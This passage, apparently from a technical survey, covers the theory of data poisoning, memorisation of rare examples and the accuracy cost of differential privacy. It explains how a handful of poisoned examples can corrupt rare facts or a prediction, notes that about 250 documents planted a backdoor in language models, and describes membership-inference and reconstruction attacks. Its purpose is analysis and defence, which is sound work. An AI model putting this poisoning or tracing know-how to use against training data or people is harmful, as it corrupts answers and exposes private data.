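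Limiting memorisation also reduces accuracy more for some people than for others. Feldman considers a population in which a minority supplies 10,000 of 60,000 training examples and the majority supplies the rest. Both have ten labels and 5,000 groups whose frequencies follow a Zipf distribution. If no example may have a memorisation score above one half, the majority loses about 1.5 percentage points of accuracy and the minority about 3.5. The minority has the same number of groups as the majority but a fifth of the examples, so more of its groups have only one or two examples.

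### The conflict with resistance to poisoning

One way to protect a model against a poisoned example is to ensure that no single example can change the probability of any prediction by more than γ. As Feldman notes, this also limits every memorisation score to γ. If γ is 0.1 and there are ten equally likely labels, the learner can fit an unpredictable singleton at most 20% of the time. In the Zipf example, this lowers accuracy by at least 6.4 percentage points.

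Without such protection, a learner that fits honest singletons will also fit a lone poisoned one. Suppose the only post about a small company's product is an attacker's false claim about its safety. This post resembles any other example from a rare group. If the model applies what it memorises to similar inputs, as it must to benefit from honest singletons, it will repeat the false claim whenever someone asks about the product.

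The result on noisy labels implies that a developer who cares only about average accuracy should accept this risk. If 1% of singletons are false, memorising them all gives the right label 99% of the time, which is much better than guessing. Each false singleton affects only a small group, typically around one in n new examples or fewer, so it hardly changes the model's average accuracy, but the attack succeeds completely for people who ask about that product.

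A model could avoid repeating unconfirmed claims by declining to answer whenever it had only one relevant training example. Each refusal would count as an error under Feldman's theorem, although a refusal may do less harm than a false answer. Groups with several honest examples are harder to corrupt, because the honest labels can outnumber a few false ones.

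## Rare cases and the number of poisoned examples that corrupt them

Availability attacks, also called indiscriminate attacks, lower a model's overall accuracy. Targeted attacks change a few chosen answers, and the attacker usually wants the rest to stay normal so that nobody notices.

A targeted attack can succeed by corrupting very few training examples. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest number of training labels an attacker must change to alter one prediction of a linear classifier. In a dataset of handwritten digits with thousands of training examples, they found that changing only two labels could make a classifier label one 0 as a 4. The average over test points was much higher, but the lowest average among the 15 datasets was still only 3% of the labels.

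### The floor on overall error

In the malicious noise model, each training example has probability η of being exposed to an attacker, who may replace it with any input and any label. Michael Kearns and Ming Li proved in 1993 that no learning algorithm can guarantee an error below α in this model once η reaches α/(1 + α).

*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) gives a short version of the proof. It uses only two inputs, a common one with frequency 1 − α and a rare one with frequency α. Two candidate rules agree on the common input, but one labels the rare input "yes" and the other labels it "no". Whenever the attacker can supply an example, they submit the rare input with the wrong label. The learner then receives the rare input with the right label at rate (1 − η)α and with the wrong label at rate η.

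These rates are equal when η = α/(1 + α). "Yes" and "no" are then equally frequent whichever rule is true, so the learner can only guess, and a wrong guess gives an error of α. More data does not help, because both labels remain equally frequent.

Solving for α gives η/(1 − η), which is the fraction f/(N − f) from the floor on poisoned averages, with examples in place of users. If one example in a thousand is corrupted, the floor on overall error is about 0.1%. Most developers would accept an error rate that low, but in the proof all of the error falls on a single input, which the model always gets wrong.

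The attack depends on adding extra copies of the rare input. If the attacker can change only labels, and only on randomly chosen examples, the rare input still makes up a share α of the data and at most a share η of its labels can be wrong. With enough data, the majority label is right whenever η is below one half, and Diochnos shows that learning remains possible at any such rate. This protection disappears if the attacker can choose which labels to change, because changing half of the rare input's labels, or α/2 of the dataset, is then enough.

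### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) propose a general limit on how much poisoning a single prediction can withstand. Suppose even the most data-efficient learner needs n clean examples to make that prediction correctly with some fixed probability, such as 90%. They conjecture that, with a training set of M examples, no defence can tolerate more than on the order of M/n poisoned examples. An attacker who adds more would be able to reduce the chance of a correct prediction to that of a random guess.

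The attacker knows the distribution of the clean data and can insert and remove examples. The conjecture has to exclude learners that ignore their data, since poisoning cannot affect a program that always outputs "Paris". Wang and colleagues exclude such learners by requiring, for example, that swapping two labels throughout the training data also swaps them in the learner's answers.

Intuitively, n examples are just enough to learn from. If more than one in every n examples is poisoned, a random sample of n will on average contain at least one poisoned example.

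Wang and colleagues support the conjecture with proofs for three kinds of problem:

- *Pure memorisation.* There are m equally common inputs with unrelated labels, so a learner has to have seen an input to know its label, and n is of order m. Each input has about M/m training examples. An attacker who deletes them leaves the learner guessing.
- *Matching clusters to names.* The learner can already sort inputs into k clusters and only has to find out which of k labels belongs to which cluster. This takes on the order of k examples. An attacker can defeat it by swapping two labels throughout the data, which changes about 2M/k examples.
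- *Gaussian classes.* Each of k classes is a round Gaussian cloud, and the learner must decide which cloud's centre is nearest to a given point. Let t be the total variation distance (the largest difference in the probability of any event) between two such clouds whose centres are as far apart as the gap between the point's distances to its two nearest centres. Wang and colleagues prove that n is at least of order k/t, and that M·t/k poisons are enough.

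The Gaussian result does not fully establish the conjecture. That would also require k/t examples to be enough to learn from, and they are not when t is small.

M/n is a reasonable guide to how many poisoned examples an attacker needs when honest examples agree, but it can be far too low when they are almost evenly split. Suppose 51% of the honest examples of some input are labeled "yes" and 49% are labeled "no". A learner needs around 10,000 examples to determine reliably which label is more common, so M/n is 100 for a training set of a million such examples. But "yes" leads by about 20,000 in the full set, so an attacker has to change about 10,000 labels to reverse a majority vote.

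### A fact found in one example in ten million

Suppose a training set has a billion examples, one in ten million of them states a certain fact, and nothing else in the data helps to infer it. About 100 examples then state the fact. An attacker can corrupt what a model learns about it by deleting those examples or by adding about 100 false ones to match them. Either way, the attacker needs to change only about 0.00001% of the data.

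The conjecture gives the same order of magnitude. A learner needs about 7 million examples for a 50% chance of having seen the fact and about 30 million for a 95% chance, so M/n lies between 33 and 144.

A larger dataset raises the number of poisoned examples needed to corrupt a fact only if it contains more honest examples of that fact. With ten billion examples and the same frequency, an attacker would need about a thousand poisoned examples. If no honest text addresses the question, the number need not grow with the dataset, which may help explain why about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models of very different sizes. For the singletons in Feldman's long-tail model, which appear only once in the training data, an attacker would need about one poisoned example.

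### How many predictions a targeted attacker can spoil

The conjecture concerns one question at a time. In *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022) ask how many questions are vulnerable. In their model, the training set and a test question are drawn at random. The attacker sees both and may replace up to ηM training examples, while the learner does not know the target question. The error is the probability that the learner gets the question wrong after the best possible attack.

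This error depends on the variety of rules the learner can choose from. The VC dimension, v, measures this variety as the size of the largest set of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. For rules of the form "yes above a certain threshold", v is 1, because they can give a single input either label but can never give "yes" to the smaller of two inputs and "no" to the larger. For linear classifiers, v is the number of input coordinates plus one.

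Hanneke and colleagues prove that the best achievable error is of order ηv when one of the rules is always right. The lower bound again relies on rare inputs. The proof uses v inputs that the rules can label in every combination. Of these, v − 1 are rare, each making up η/2 of the data, and the remaining input makes up the rest. A rare input has about ηM/2 training examples on average, and the attacker can change ηM examples, which is often enough to relabel all of them. The attacker sees which rare input is the target and relabels its examples. The learner can then only guess the right label, because the labels of the other inputs are consistent with either answer. Rare inputs make up about ηv/2 of all test inputs, so the error is of order ηv.

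Kearns and Li's attacker corrupted only one rare input, with a frequency of about η, because the attacker had to choose the poisoned examples before seeing the test input. An attacker who knows the test input can use the same number of poisoned examples against any of v rare inputs.

Suppose one example in a million is poisoned (η = 10⁻⁶) and v is 100,000, as for a linear classifier with about 100,000 input coordinates. Ignoring constants, the error is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁵ = 0.1, so the attacker could spoil one answer in ten. With the proven constants, the best achievable error for the hardest data distribution is above ηv/32, or 0.3%, and below 42ηv, which is more than 100% here. The theorem therefore establishes how the error grows with η and v, but not the 10% figure.

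### When no rule is always right

On many questions, honest people give different answers to the same input, as the tennis fans do, so no rule can be perfect. Theorists then measure the excess error, which is the learner's error minus the best rule's. In *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) prove that the smallest excess error a learner can guarantee is of order √(ηv), up to logarithmic factors. With the same numbers as before, this is √0.1, or about 32 percentage points instead of 10. The lower bound they prove is 36 times smaller, at 0.9 points.

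Only learners that make random choices can achieve this rate. Hanneke and colleagues use a game to show why deterministic learners fail. The training data are tosses of a coin, and the learner has to predict one further toss whose outcome the attacker already knows.

Any sensible deterministic learner predicts tails if all the training tosses were tails, and heads if they were all heads. So as the coin's probability of heads goes from 0 to 1, the learner's probability of predicting heads goes continuously from 0 to 1, and for some coin it is exactly one half. With that coin, an attacker could reverse the prediction for almost any training set by changing only a few tosses.

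For a learner that takes a majority vote, the vulnerable coin is a fair one. In a million fair tosses, the number of heads is typically within about 500 of half a million, so an attacker can usually reverse the majority by changing a few hundred tosses. Hanneke and colleagues' proof implies that changing about 3,800 of a million tosses (0.4%) is enough to make any deterministic learner wrong almost every time on its vulnerable coin, whereas random guessing would be wrong only half the time.

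This failure is serious only when even the best rule is often wrong. Hanneke and colleagues also construct a deterministic learner whose error is at most a constant times the best rule's error, plus a term of order ηv. They do not know the smallest possible constant but prove that it is at least 2.

A randomised learner can limit the effect of poisoning in the coin game by taking a majority vote over a random sample of about 1/η tosses. If η is one in ten thousand, the sample has 10,000 tosses, and on average one of them is poisoned. The majority typically leads by about 100, so the chance that one toss decides the vote is about 1%, which is √η. A small sample is also a less reliable guide to which side is more common, and this adds another error of order √η.

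No learner can do much better. To be accurate on clean data, a learner must go from nearly always predicting tails to nearly always predicting heads as the coin's probability of heads rises from ½ − √η to ½ + √η. This range contains about 2/√η steps of width η, so in at least one of them the learner's probability of predicting heads must change by order √η. If the coin's probability of heads lies in that step, an attacker can make the data look as if they came from a slightly different coin, in whichever direction causes more mistakes.

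With v different coins, each accounts for 1/v of the training data. An attacker who knows which coin comes next can use the whole poisoning budget on that coin, so the poisoned share of its tosses is ηv, and the excess error is of order √(ηv).

Chornomaz and colleagues prove that a suitably designed learner does just as well even if the attacker sees its random numbers before poisoning the data. Different random numbers may make the learner vulnerable on different coins, but the attacker sees the numbers only after the coin is fixed.

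### Splitting the data and voting

Hanneke and colleagues' upper bound of order ηv comes from a partition-and-vote defence. A well-known version is Levine and Feizi's Deep Partition Aggregation. A fixed function of each example's content assigns it to one of k parts, and the developer trains a separate model on each part. The models then vote on the answer. Inserting or removing an example affects only one part, so it can change at most one vote. If 700 of 1,000 models give one answer and 300 give another, 199 poisoned examples cannot change the result.

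Counting votes is enough to obtain this guarantee, but for an ordinary classifier, the number of poisoned examples that a prediction withstands is much harder to find. Gupta and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete even for linear classifiers and attackers who change only labels, so there is probably no fast method that always gives the exact answer. Their tool also splits the data. It finds the smallest number of label changes needed to change the prediction in each part, then adds these numbers to get a lower bound for the whole dataset.

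Partition-and-vote comes close to the limit in the Lethal Dose Conjecture. If a model needs n examples to answer a question reliably, the developer can split M training examples into M/n parts, and the vote withstands on the order of M/n poisoned examples. Wang and colleagues conclude that, if the conjecture is true, the way to build stronger defences is to find learners that need less data.

They tested this with data augmentation, which trains a model on altered copies of each image. Better augmentation let models reach the same accuracy with half as many images on CIFAR-10, and with a quarter to a third as many on a collection of German traffic signs. When each model needs fewer images, the developer can divide the data into more parts. The number of poisons the vote was guaranteed to withstand roughly doubled on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled on the traffic signs, at similar accuracy.

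To handle an expected ηM poisoned examples, Hanneke and colleagues split the data into about 7ηM parts, so that the poison can reach only about a seventh of them. The vote is safe if fewer than a sixth of the models would have been wrong without an attack. The chance that a sixth or more are wrong is at most six times the models' average error. Each part has about 1/(7η) examples, and the best learner's error on that many is at most 7ηv. Multiplying by six gives the bound of 42ηv.

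For η = 10⁻⁶, each model trains on only about 143,000 examples, however large the whole dataset is. That may be enough for a simple classifier but is far too little for a capable language model.

### What voting costs in rare cases

Splitting the data reduces accuracy most on rare cases. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 100 of a billion training examples support a fact. With 1,000 parts, only about 95 of the models will be trained on any of those examples. If the other 905 give the same plausible wrong answer, the right answer loses the vote even without an attack. With 33 parts, about 31 models will be trained on at least one of the examples and the right answer wins easily, but the guarantee covers only about 15 poisoned examples.

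However the developer divides the data among models, a fact that appears only once reaches only one of them. In the example with Zipf's law, guessing on groups with one example lowered accuracy by about 7 percentage points. A vote among many models would lower accuracy by most of that amount, and would lose additional accuracy on groups with two or three examples.

The uninformed models could abstain, as in one experiment by Wang and colleagues, where the learner casts no vote if none of its training examples resembles the question. With 1,000 parts, only the 95 informed models would then vote on the rare fact, and an attacker would need at least 48 poisoned examples to change the answer. With abstention, the vote can also be correct on a fact that appears only once, but a single poisoned example in another part is then enough to produce a tie.

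### Why overall accuracy is harder to damage

*What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (Suya, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) points out that bounds for single predictions can greatly overstate the threat to overall accuracy. An attacker who knows the question can tailor the poisoned examples to it, but an attack on overall accuracy must use one set of poisoned examples against every question. In the memorisation problem with ten million facts and a billion examples, 100 poisoned examples can corrupt any one fact, so corrupting all of them takes a billion. An attacker with 10,000 poisoned examples can corrupt about 100 facts, or one question in 100,000, which is the same as the poisoned share of the data.

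Guarantees based on voting are also pessimistic. On MNIST, a refined partition-and-vote method with 1,200 parts cannot guarantee any correct answers once 600 of the 60,000 training images (1%) are poisoned. Yet the strongest indiscriminate attack that Suya and colleagues cite used 3% poison and lowered an undefended network's accuracy only from over 99% to about 90%. Part of this gap comes from the method itself, because 600 poisoned images can affect half of the 1,200 parts, and the vote cannot guarantee a correct answer once half the parts may be corrupted.

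Wang and colleagues prefer bounds for single predictions because these can be combined to describe the whole test set, while an overall figure does not show which predictions are fragile. They expect, for example, that it takes more poisoned examples to change the prediction for a handwritten 1 than for an 8, which is easier to confuse with other digits.

Overall attacks can still do great damage when many predictions depend on the same few parameters. Suya and colleagues ran the best known attacks on undefended linear classifiers, adding poisoned examples equal to 3% of the clean data. The table shows their results for support vector machines, a standard type of linear classifier.

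| Task | Error before attack | Increase in error (points) | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ room for poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6 or 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| MNIST, 1 or 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Adult (income from census data) | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST, 4 or 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Photographs of dogs or fish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron (spam or genuine email) | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

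The last two columns describe the data along the direction the classifier uses to tell the classes apart. Separation is the distance between the averages of the two classes, and spread is the standard deviation within them. When separation is large compared with spread, few examples lie near the boundary, so a small shift in the boundary causes few mistakes. The room for poison is the range that permitted inputs can cover in this direction. A poisoned image cannot have pixels darker than black or brighter than white, which limits how far it can shift the boundary.

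Suya and colleagues prove that the error after any attack is at most the classifier's loss on clean data plus a term that grows with the amount of poison and the range of values the poisoned examples can take. They also tested the effect of this range on a classifier that tells 1 from 7. When they allowed poisoned pixels to be up to three times as bright as real ones, poisoning raised the error by 4.4 points instead of 2.2.

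A model can have low error before an attack and still be vulnerable to it. Removing the 3% of Enron emails closest to the decision boundary reduced the initial error to 0.2%, but the attack still added 33.1 percentage points.

At this level of poisoning, Kearns and Li's lower bound on error is about 3%. The error increases in the first three rows are close to that, but the increase for the Enron spam filter is about ten times as large. The bound therefore cannot explain the damage to the spam filter, and a better learning method might avoid much of it. Filtering out extreme examples helped only a little, lowering the error under attack from 34.8% to 28.8%.

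This evidence is mostly correlational and is weaker for neural networks. When Suya and colleagues compared a small network on MNIST with a larger one of a different design on CIFAR-10, both measures wrongly suggested that the CIFAR-10 network would be harder to poison.

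## What differential privacy costs in accuracy

Differential privacy makes a model less accurate even if every user is honest. The noise that hides each user also obscures what the users have in common, and theorists have proved that some of this loss of accuracy is unavoidable. Their proofs start from an attack that detects whose data went into an average.

### How an average gives away its contributors

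In 2008, Homer and colleagues showed that the average results of a genetic study can reveal who took part. Such studies published the frequency of many genetic variants among patients with a certain disease. Anyone who had a person's DNA and data on a comparable population could use those figures to tell whether that person was one of the patients. *Robust Traceability from Trace Amounts* (Dwork, Smith and colleagues, 2015) reports that this surprised geneticists and led to very restrictive rules on access to such figures in studies funded by the US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust.

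In a small example of the attack, three people answer six yes-or-no questions, recorded as +1 and −1, and somebody publishes the average answer to each question. An attacker who has one person's six answers multiplies each answer by that question's published average and adds up the products.

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 2.67 |
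| Ben | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | 2.67 |
| Cem | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 2.00 |
| Published average | 0.33 | 0.33 | −1 | +1 | 0.33 | −0.33 | |
| Dia (did not take part) | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | 0.00 |

Participants score higher because their own answers are part of the averages, which adds 6/3 = 2 to each participant's score. The rest of the score comes from chance agreement with the other two participants. If yes and no are equally common in the population, an outsider's score is zero on average.

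An outsider could easily score 2 by luck when there are only six questions. With 100 people and 10,000 questions, each participant's own answers add 10,000/100 = 100 to their score, while chance agreement typically adds or subtracts only about 10. The attacker can therefore separate participants from outsiders almost perfectly.

Dwork and colleagues prove that the attack works however the publisher distorts the averages, as long as they stay within a small constant of the true values. The attacker also needs the answers of one other random member of the population, whose score serves as a baseline because some answers may be more common than others.

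The attack needs more questions when the averages are this crude. The N participants' scores still add up to an amount proportional to the number of questions d, or about d/N each on average. But an outsider's score may now fluctuate by about √d, so the attack works only once d exceeds roughly N². For 1,000 people, this means about a million questions, ignoring constants and logarithms, and the attacker may identify only one participant. More accurate averages expose more people. With averages accurate to within 0.1, about 10,000 questions are enough to identify around 100 of the 1,000 participants, given a larger reference group.

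A publisher who already knew the population's true averages could avoid this by publishing them. The proof therefore assumes that the true averages could lie anywhere in a wide range. An accurate publisher then has to rely on the participants' answers, which creates the correlation that the attacker measures. Dwork and colleagues also exclude cases where the publisher has only a few possible values to choose from. If the true share of yes answers is either 30% or 70%, for example, the publisher can print whichever is closer to the data, and one person's answer almost never changes the choice.

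### From the attack to a lower bound

Differential privacy prevents this attack from working because it limits how much any test result can depend on one person's participation. *Lecture 22* (Brown, 2026) derives a lower bound from this conflict. Each of N people has a vector of d coordinates, which vary independently with variance 1 around an unknown mean μ. A private algorithm publishes an estimate of μ with a typical error of r. A person's score is the sum, over all coordinates, of the estimate's error times the person's deviation from μ.

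1. The participants' scores add up to at least d/2 on average. For the plain average of the data the total would be d, and an estimate reasonably close to the plain average keeps at least half of it.
2. An outsider's score is zero on average, and its typical size is at most r, because the outsider's data had no influence on the estimate.
3. Under differential privacy, participants must look almost like outsiders. If ε is at most 1 and δ is negligible, a participant's average score can therefore be at most about 2εr.

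The N participants together can score at most 2εrN, and they must score at least d/2. So

r ≥ d/(4εN), or squared error ≥ d²/(16ε²N²).

A more accurate estimate has a smaller r, which reduces the scores that privacy permits but not the total that step 1 requires. The two can be reconciled only with more users, fewer coordinates or a larger ε.

Brown also describes a private algorithm with a squared error of order d/N + d²·log(1/δ)/(ε²N²), so the lower bound is nearly tight. The first term is the sampling error that would exist without privacy. The second is the error that privacy adds, and it exceeds the sampling error when d is larger than about ε²N.

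All users in this proof draw their data from the same distribution. El-Mhamdi and colleagues suggest that learning from similar users is "intuitively" private, because removing one of them hardly changes the best model. In high dimensions, this intuition fails if each user supplies only one vector, because the random part of that vector is enough to identify the user. The intuition becomes more accurate as each user supplies more data.

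The argument is called fingerprinting after a technique for watermarking digital content. A distributor puts a different pattern of marks in each customer's copy. If some customers combine their copies into a pirated one, a tracing algorithm can still identify at least one of them. *Fingerprinting Codes and the Price of Approximate Differential Privacy* (2013), by Bun, Ullman and Vadhan, treats the customers' patterns as private records and the published averages as the pirated copy. It proves that publishing d averages privately requires data from about √d people, even if the averages need only be accurate to within 1/3. In *Between Pure and Approximate Differential Privacy* (2015), Steinke and Ullman then found how the required number of people depends on δ.

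### A trillion parameters and a billion users

El-Mhamdi and colleagues use a version of the bound for vectors in a ball of radius Δ. For every private algorithm, there is a dataset on which the squared error is at least of order

dΔ²/N²,

up to logarithms and a factor that grows as the privacy guarantee gets stricter. They adapt it from Kattis and Nikolov (2016), in *Lower Bounds for Differential Privacy from Gaussian Width*, who place a cube inside the ball. The fingerprinting bound applies to data at the corners of the cube, and an algorithm that handles every dataset in the ball has to handle those too.

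El-Mhamdi and colleagues divide their bound by (log 2d)⁴, which is about 640,000 for a trillion parameters if the logarithm is natural. This would reduce a squared error of a million to about 1.6. But the division is necessary only for shapes more general than a ball. For a ball, Kattis and Nikolov prove the bound dΔ²/N² without it, provided the error is at most a tenth of Δ.

Now suppose that d = 10¹², N = 10⁹ and Δ² = d. The bound on the squared error is then d²/N², or 10⁶. It falls below 1 only if there are more users than parameters, which here would take more than a thousand times as many users. El-Mhamdi and colleagues conclude that accuracy requires d to be far below N.

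Relative to Δ², however, the squared error is only 10⁻⁶, as in the poisoning example. The relative error is √d/N, which is small when N is well above √d. Here √d is one million, and a billion users is a thousand times that. If N were below √d, an algorithm could ignore the data and output zero, with error at most Δ.

The privacy factor makes both figures somewhat worse. A standard method, the Gaussian mechanism, adds independent random noise to every coordinate of the average. Kattis and Nikolov prove that for a ball, no other method does better by more than a constant factor. With δ = 10⁻¹², its error is about 7,900, or 0.8% of Δ, when ε = 1, and about 7.6% of Δ when ε = 0.1.

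Neither reading shows whether training would succeed, because the average gradient may be much shorter than Δ. If its length is 1,000, noise of length 7,900 is about eight times as long. An attacker could aim an error of that length directly against the gradient. Random noise is far less harmful because it is spread over a trillion directions, so its component along the gradient is typically about 0.008. A small enough step therefore still reduces the loss.

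But the noise in all the other directions limits how large the step can be. For the squared-distance loss, one full step along the exact gradient would reach the minimum. With this noise, the best step is 1/64 as long and removes only 1/64 of the excess loss. Training then takes many steps, and each one uses up some of the privacy budget by releasing another noisy average.

For convex losses, theorists have worked out the total cost. Menart and Nikolov (2025), in *On the Gradient Complexity of Private Optimization with Private Oracles*, report that the smallest excess loss a private learner can guarantee is of order

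BL · (1/√N + √(d · log(1/δ))/(εN)),

where B is the width of the region in which the learner searches for parameters and L is the greatest possible length of one user's gradient. The product BL is the most that one user's loss can vary within that region. With the same trillion parameters and billion users, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻¹², privacy costs about 0.5% of BL, compared with 0.003% for sampling error. A whole training run is therefore about as costly as a single private average, relative to the scale of the problem. This is much less alarming than a squared error of a million, though for a neural network, whose loss is not convex, there is no such guarantee.

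Privacy also makes training slower. The usual private training method, DP-SGD, adds Gaussian noise to the average gradient of each batch. Menart and Nikolov prove that for some convex losses with sharp corners, the number of gradients DP-SGD must compute grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of parameters. With a trillion parameters and batches of a million, it needs on the order of 20 billion gradients to get within 0.01 of the minimum loss, while about 10,000 are enough without privacy.

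### When the number of parameters drops out

These bounds assume that users' vectors may vary equally in all d directions. Real data often vary a lot in a few directions and hardly at all in the rest. The effective dimension, which is the total variance divided by the largest variance in any direction, can then be far below d.

Dagan, Jordan and colleagues (2024), in *Dimension-free Private Mean Estimation for Anisotropic Distributions*, give an algorithm whose error does not depend on d at all, if it has the covariance of the data in advance. Let σ₁, σ₂ and so on be the standard deviations along the data's main directions. The error is of order

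√(Σσᵢ²/N) + Σσᵢ/(εN),

up to logarithms, where the first term is the ordinary sampling error and the second is the cost of privacy. They also prove that no private algorithm can do much better.

The algorithm adds less noise in directions where people's vectors vary little, because less noise is enough to hide any one person's vector there. It first has to remove outliers, because hiding a single extreme vector would take far more noise. Earlier methods checked the coordinates one by one, which required at least √d people. Dagan and colleagues instead keep a group of vectors that are all reasonably close to each other, and the number of people this requires does not grow with d.

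Suppose there are a trillion parameters, a billion users and ε = 1, and the data has a standard deviation of 1 in a million directions and one-trillionth in the rest. The standard deviations sum to about a million, so the privacy error is about 10⁶/10⁹ = 0.001. This is much smaller than the sampling error of 0.03, so privacy adds little to the total error. Adding equal noise in every direction would give a privacy error of about 1. If the data had a standard deviation of 1 in all trillion directions, the privacy error would be about 1,000.

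This improvement requires δ > 0. With δ = 0 (pure differential privacy), the required number of people is at least proportional to d/ε even for constant accuracy, and Dagan and colleagues note that concentrated data do not lower this requirement. In that case, El-Mhamdi and colleagues are right that a trillion parameters require roughly a trillion users.

### Learning the important directions privately

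A developer will rarely know the covariance of users' gradients in advance. Estimating it from the same users reveals information about them, so the estimate has to be private too. Gaucher, Linder and colleagues (2026) prove in *Dimension-Free Private Mean Estimation is Impossible Without the Covariance* that this requirement can make the error depend on the number of parameters, d, again. With N users, the error can grow by a factor of about √(d/N), which is about 32 for a trillion parameters and a billion users.

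In their example, the data vary only within a random subspace of k dimensions, and k is larger than the number of users. Each user's vector reveals at most one new direction of the subspace, so many directions remain unseen. If the algorithm added noise only in the directions that appeared in the data, removing a user would remove that user's direction from the output, and an observer could see that the user had left. To hide every possible user, the algorithm must add noise in every direction that might belong to the subspace. The unseen directions could lie almost anywhere, so it must add noise in nearly all d directions.

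Gaucher and colleagues prove that, when k is at least N·log N, the error is then at least √(dk)/N with probability at least one quarter. For a billion users, k must be at least about 21 billion. If k is 25 billion and d is a trillion, the error is at least 158, compared with about 30 if the algorithm were given the covariance. This ratio is about 5, smaller than the headline figure of 32, because the headline figure ignores logarithms.

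An error of 158 is only 0.1% of the typical distance between a user's vector and the mean, which is √k, or about 158,000. This relative error, √d/N, is the same as for data that vary equally in all directions, so the subspace does not reduce the relative error if the algorithm cannot learn it.

If there are more than k users, the algorithm can learn this subspace exactly and privately, and the error no longer depends on d. In the earlier example with a million important directions, a billion users would be enough. The theorem is therefore a serious obstacle only if users' data vary in more directions than there are users. Whether language-model gradients vary in that many directions is an empirical question. A developer might also find the important directions from public data, which would use none of the privacy budget.

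A developer may know the main directions in the data and lack only how much the data vary along each. The error can then grow by a factor of √d/N^1.5. For a trillion parameters (d), this factor is about 32 with 1,000 users (N), but it falls to about 1, meaning no added error, with about 10,000.

Gaucher and colleagues also consider a stricter measure of accuracy, which permits error in each direction in proportion to how much the data vary there. It permits no error in a direction where the data don't vary. For unknown covariance and N at most d − 2, they construct data for which every private algorithm has infinite error except with probability Nδ, which is 0.1% for a billion users and δ = 10⁻¹². By this measure, accuracy requires about as many users as parameters.

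Learning the structure of data privately can take many more examples than learning it without privacy, even when that structure is simple. Kumar, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *On the Curse of Dimensionality in Private Sparse Covariance Estimation and PCA*, study covariances of d coordinates in which each coordinate is related to at most k others. Estimating such a covariance takes about k² examples without privacy, ignoring logarithms, and at least about k² + k√d with it. For a million coordinates and k = 10, privacy raises the requirement from about 100 examples to about 10,000. If a private algorithm needs to find only the direction of greatest variation, and that direction involves at most k coordinates, then about k⁴ examples are enough, with only a logarithmic dependence on d.

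### What accurate convex models reveal

A model might violate differential privacy while leaking almost nothing in practice, because the definition protects even against an attacker who has all the training data except one example. *On the Dichotomy Between Privacy and Traceability in ℓp Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Voitovych, Haghifam and colleagues, 2025) shows that in convex learning, accurate learners cannot violate differential privacy while leaking so little.

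A training example is traceable if a test applied to the trained model can identify it as part of the training set, with few false alarms on new examples. In the hardest convex problems, a learner that is more accurate than any private one by a logarithmic factor must have on the order of 1/α² traceable examples, where α is its excess loss. Learning to that accuracy takes only about 1/α² examples, so if the learner uses no more data than it needs, a constant fraction of its training set is traceable. A learner whose error only matches that of the best private method need not have any traceable examples.

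For a problem with a billion parameters, a million examples and BL = 1, the smallest excess loss a learner can guarantee is about 0.001 without privacy and about 0.03 with differential privacy at ε = 1, ignoring constants and logarithms. If a learner achieves 0.002, on the order of 250,000 of its examples are traceable.

This result extends the fingerprinting argument from averages to a broad class of training problems, and from a privacy violation to a successful attack on much of the training set. It does not require rare groups in the data, as the memorisation of singletons does. But it applies to the worst case in that class, and the pattern does not hold for all kinds of learning. Voitovych and colleagues give the example of classification rules that answer "yes" above a certain threshold. With infinitely many possible inputs, no private learner exists for these rules, yet an accurate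 learner can keep the number of traceable examples below a fixed bound, however large the training set is.

The tests above only determine whether a given example was in the training set. Producing training examples without being given candidates is harder. Levi and Dagan (2026), in *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners*, show that an attacker with a good enough test can do this too, if the attacker designs the data distribution.

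The attacker draws up a long list of candidates, and the training examples come from this list. The attacker tests every candidate and outputs those that pass. For 1,000 training examples and a failure probability of about 1%, the list has 100 million candidates, so the test must wrongly pass a candidate that was not in the training set at most about once in ten billion tries. In convex problems, Levi and Dagan construct data for which such a test exists and recovers a constant fraction of the training set. They also avoid an impossibly long list by dividing the possible examples into categories and constructing one candidate for each.

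Convex learners that must be accurate on every distribution cannot guarantee even that reconstruction is impossible, so developers cannot keep their accuracy by settling for this weaker guarantee instead of differential privacy. The result relies on extreme assumptions, though. The attacker chooses a distribution to suit the learner and has its exact parameters, and the number of parameters d must be at least of order n⁸ for n training examples, which is on the order of 10²⁴ parameters for 1,000 examples.

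### Protecting records or people

The loss of accuracy also depends on whether the privacy guarantee is record-level or user-level. Record-level privacy reduces accuracy less, but it may protect very little if a person repeats a secret. In the earlier example of five emails at ε = 3, the limit rises from e³ to e¹⁵.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 1% chance that the secret is true. If δ = 0, a guarantee of ε = 3 prevents the model's output from raising this above 17%, while ε = 15 allows it to rise to 99.997%. The actual leak may be smaller, but the guarantee does not assure a developer that it will be.

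A developer could restore the protection by dividing the budget, for example by giving each of the five emails ε = 0.6, for a total of 3. If each user has m records and any number of them may contain the secret, each record gets ε/m. The privacy error of an average is proportional to 1/ε, so it becomes m times as large.

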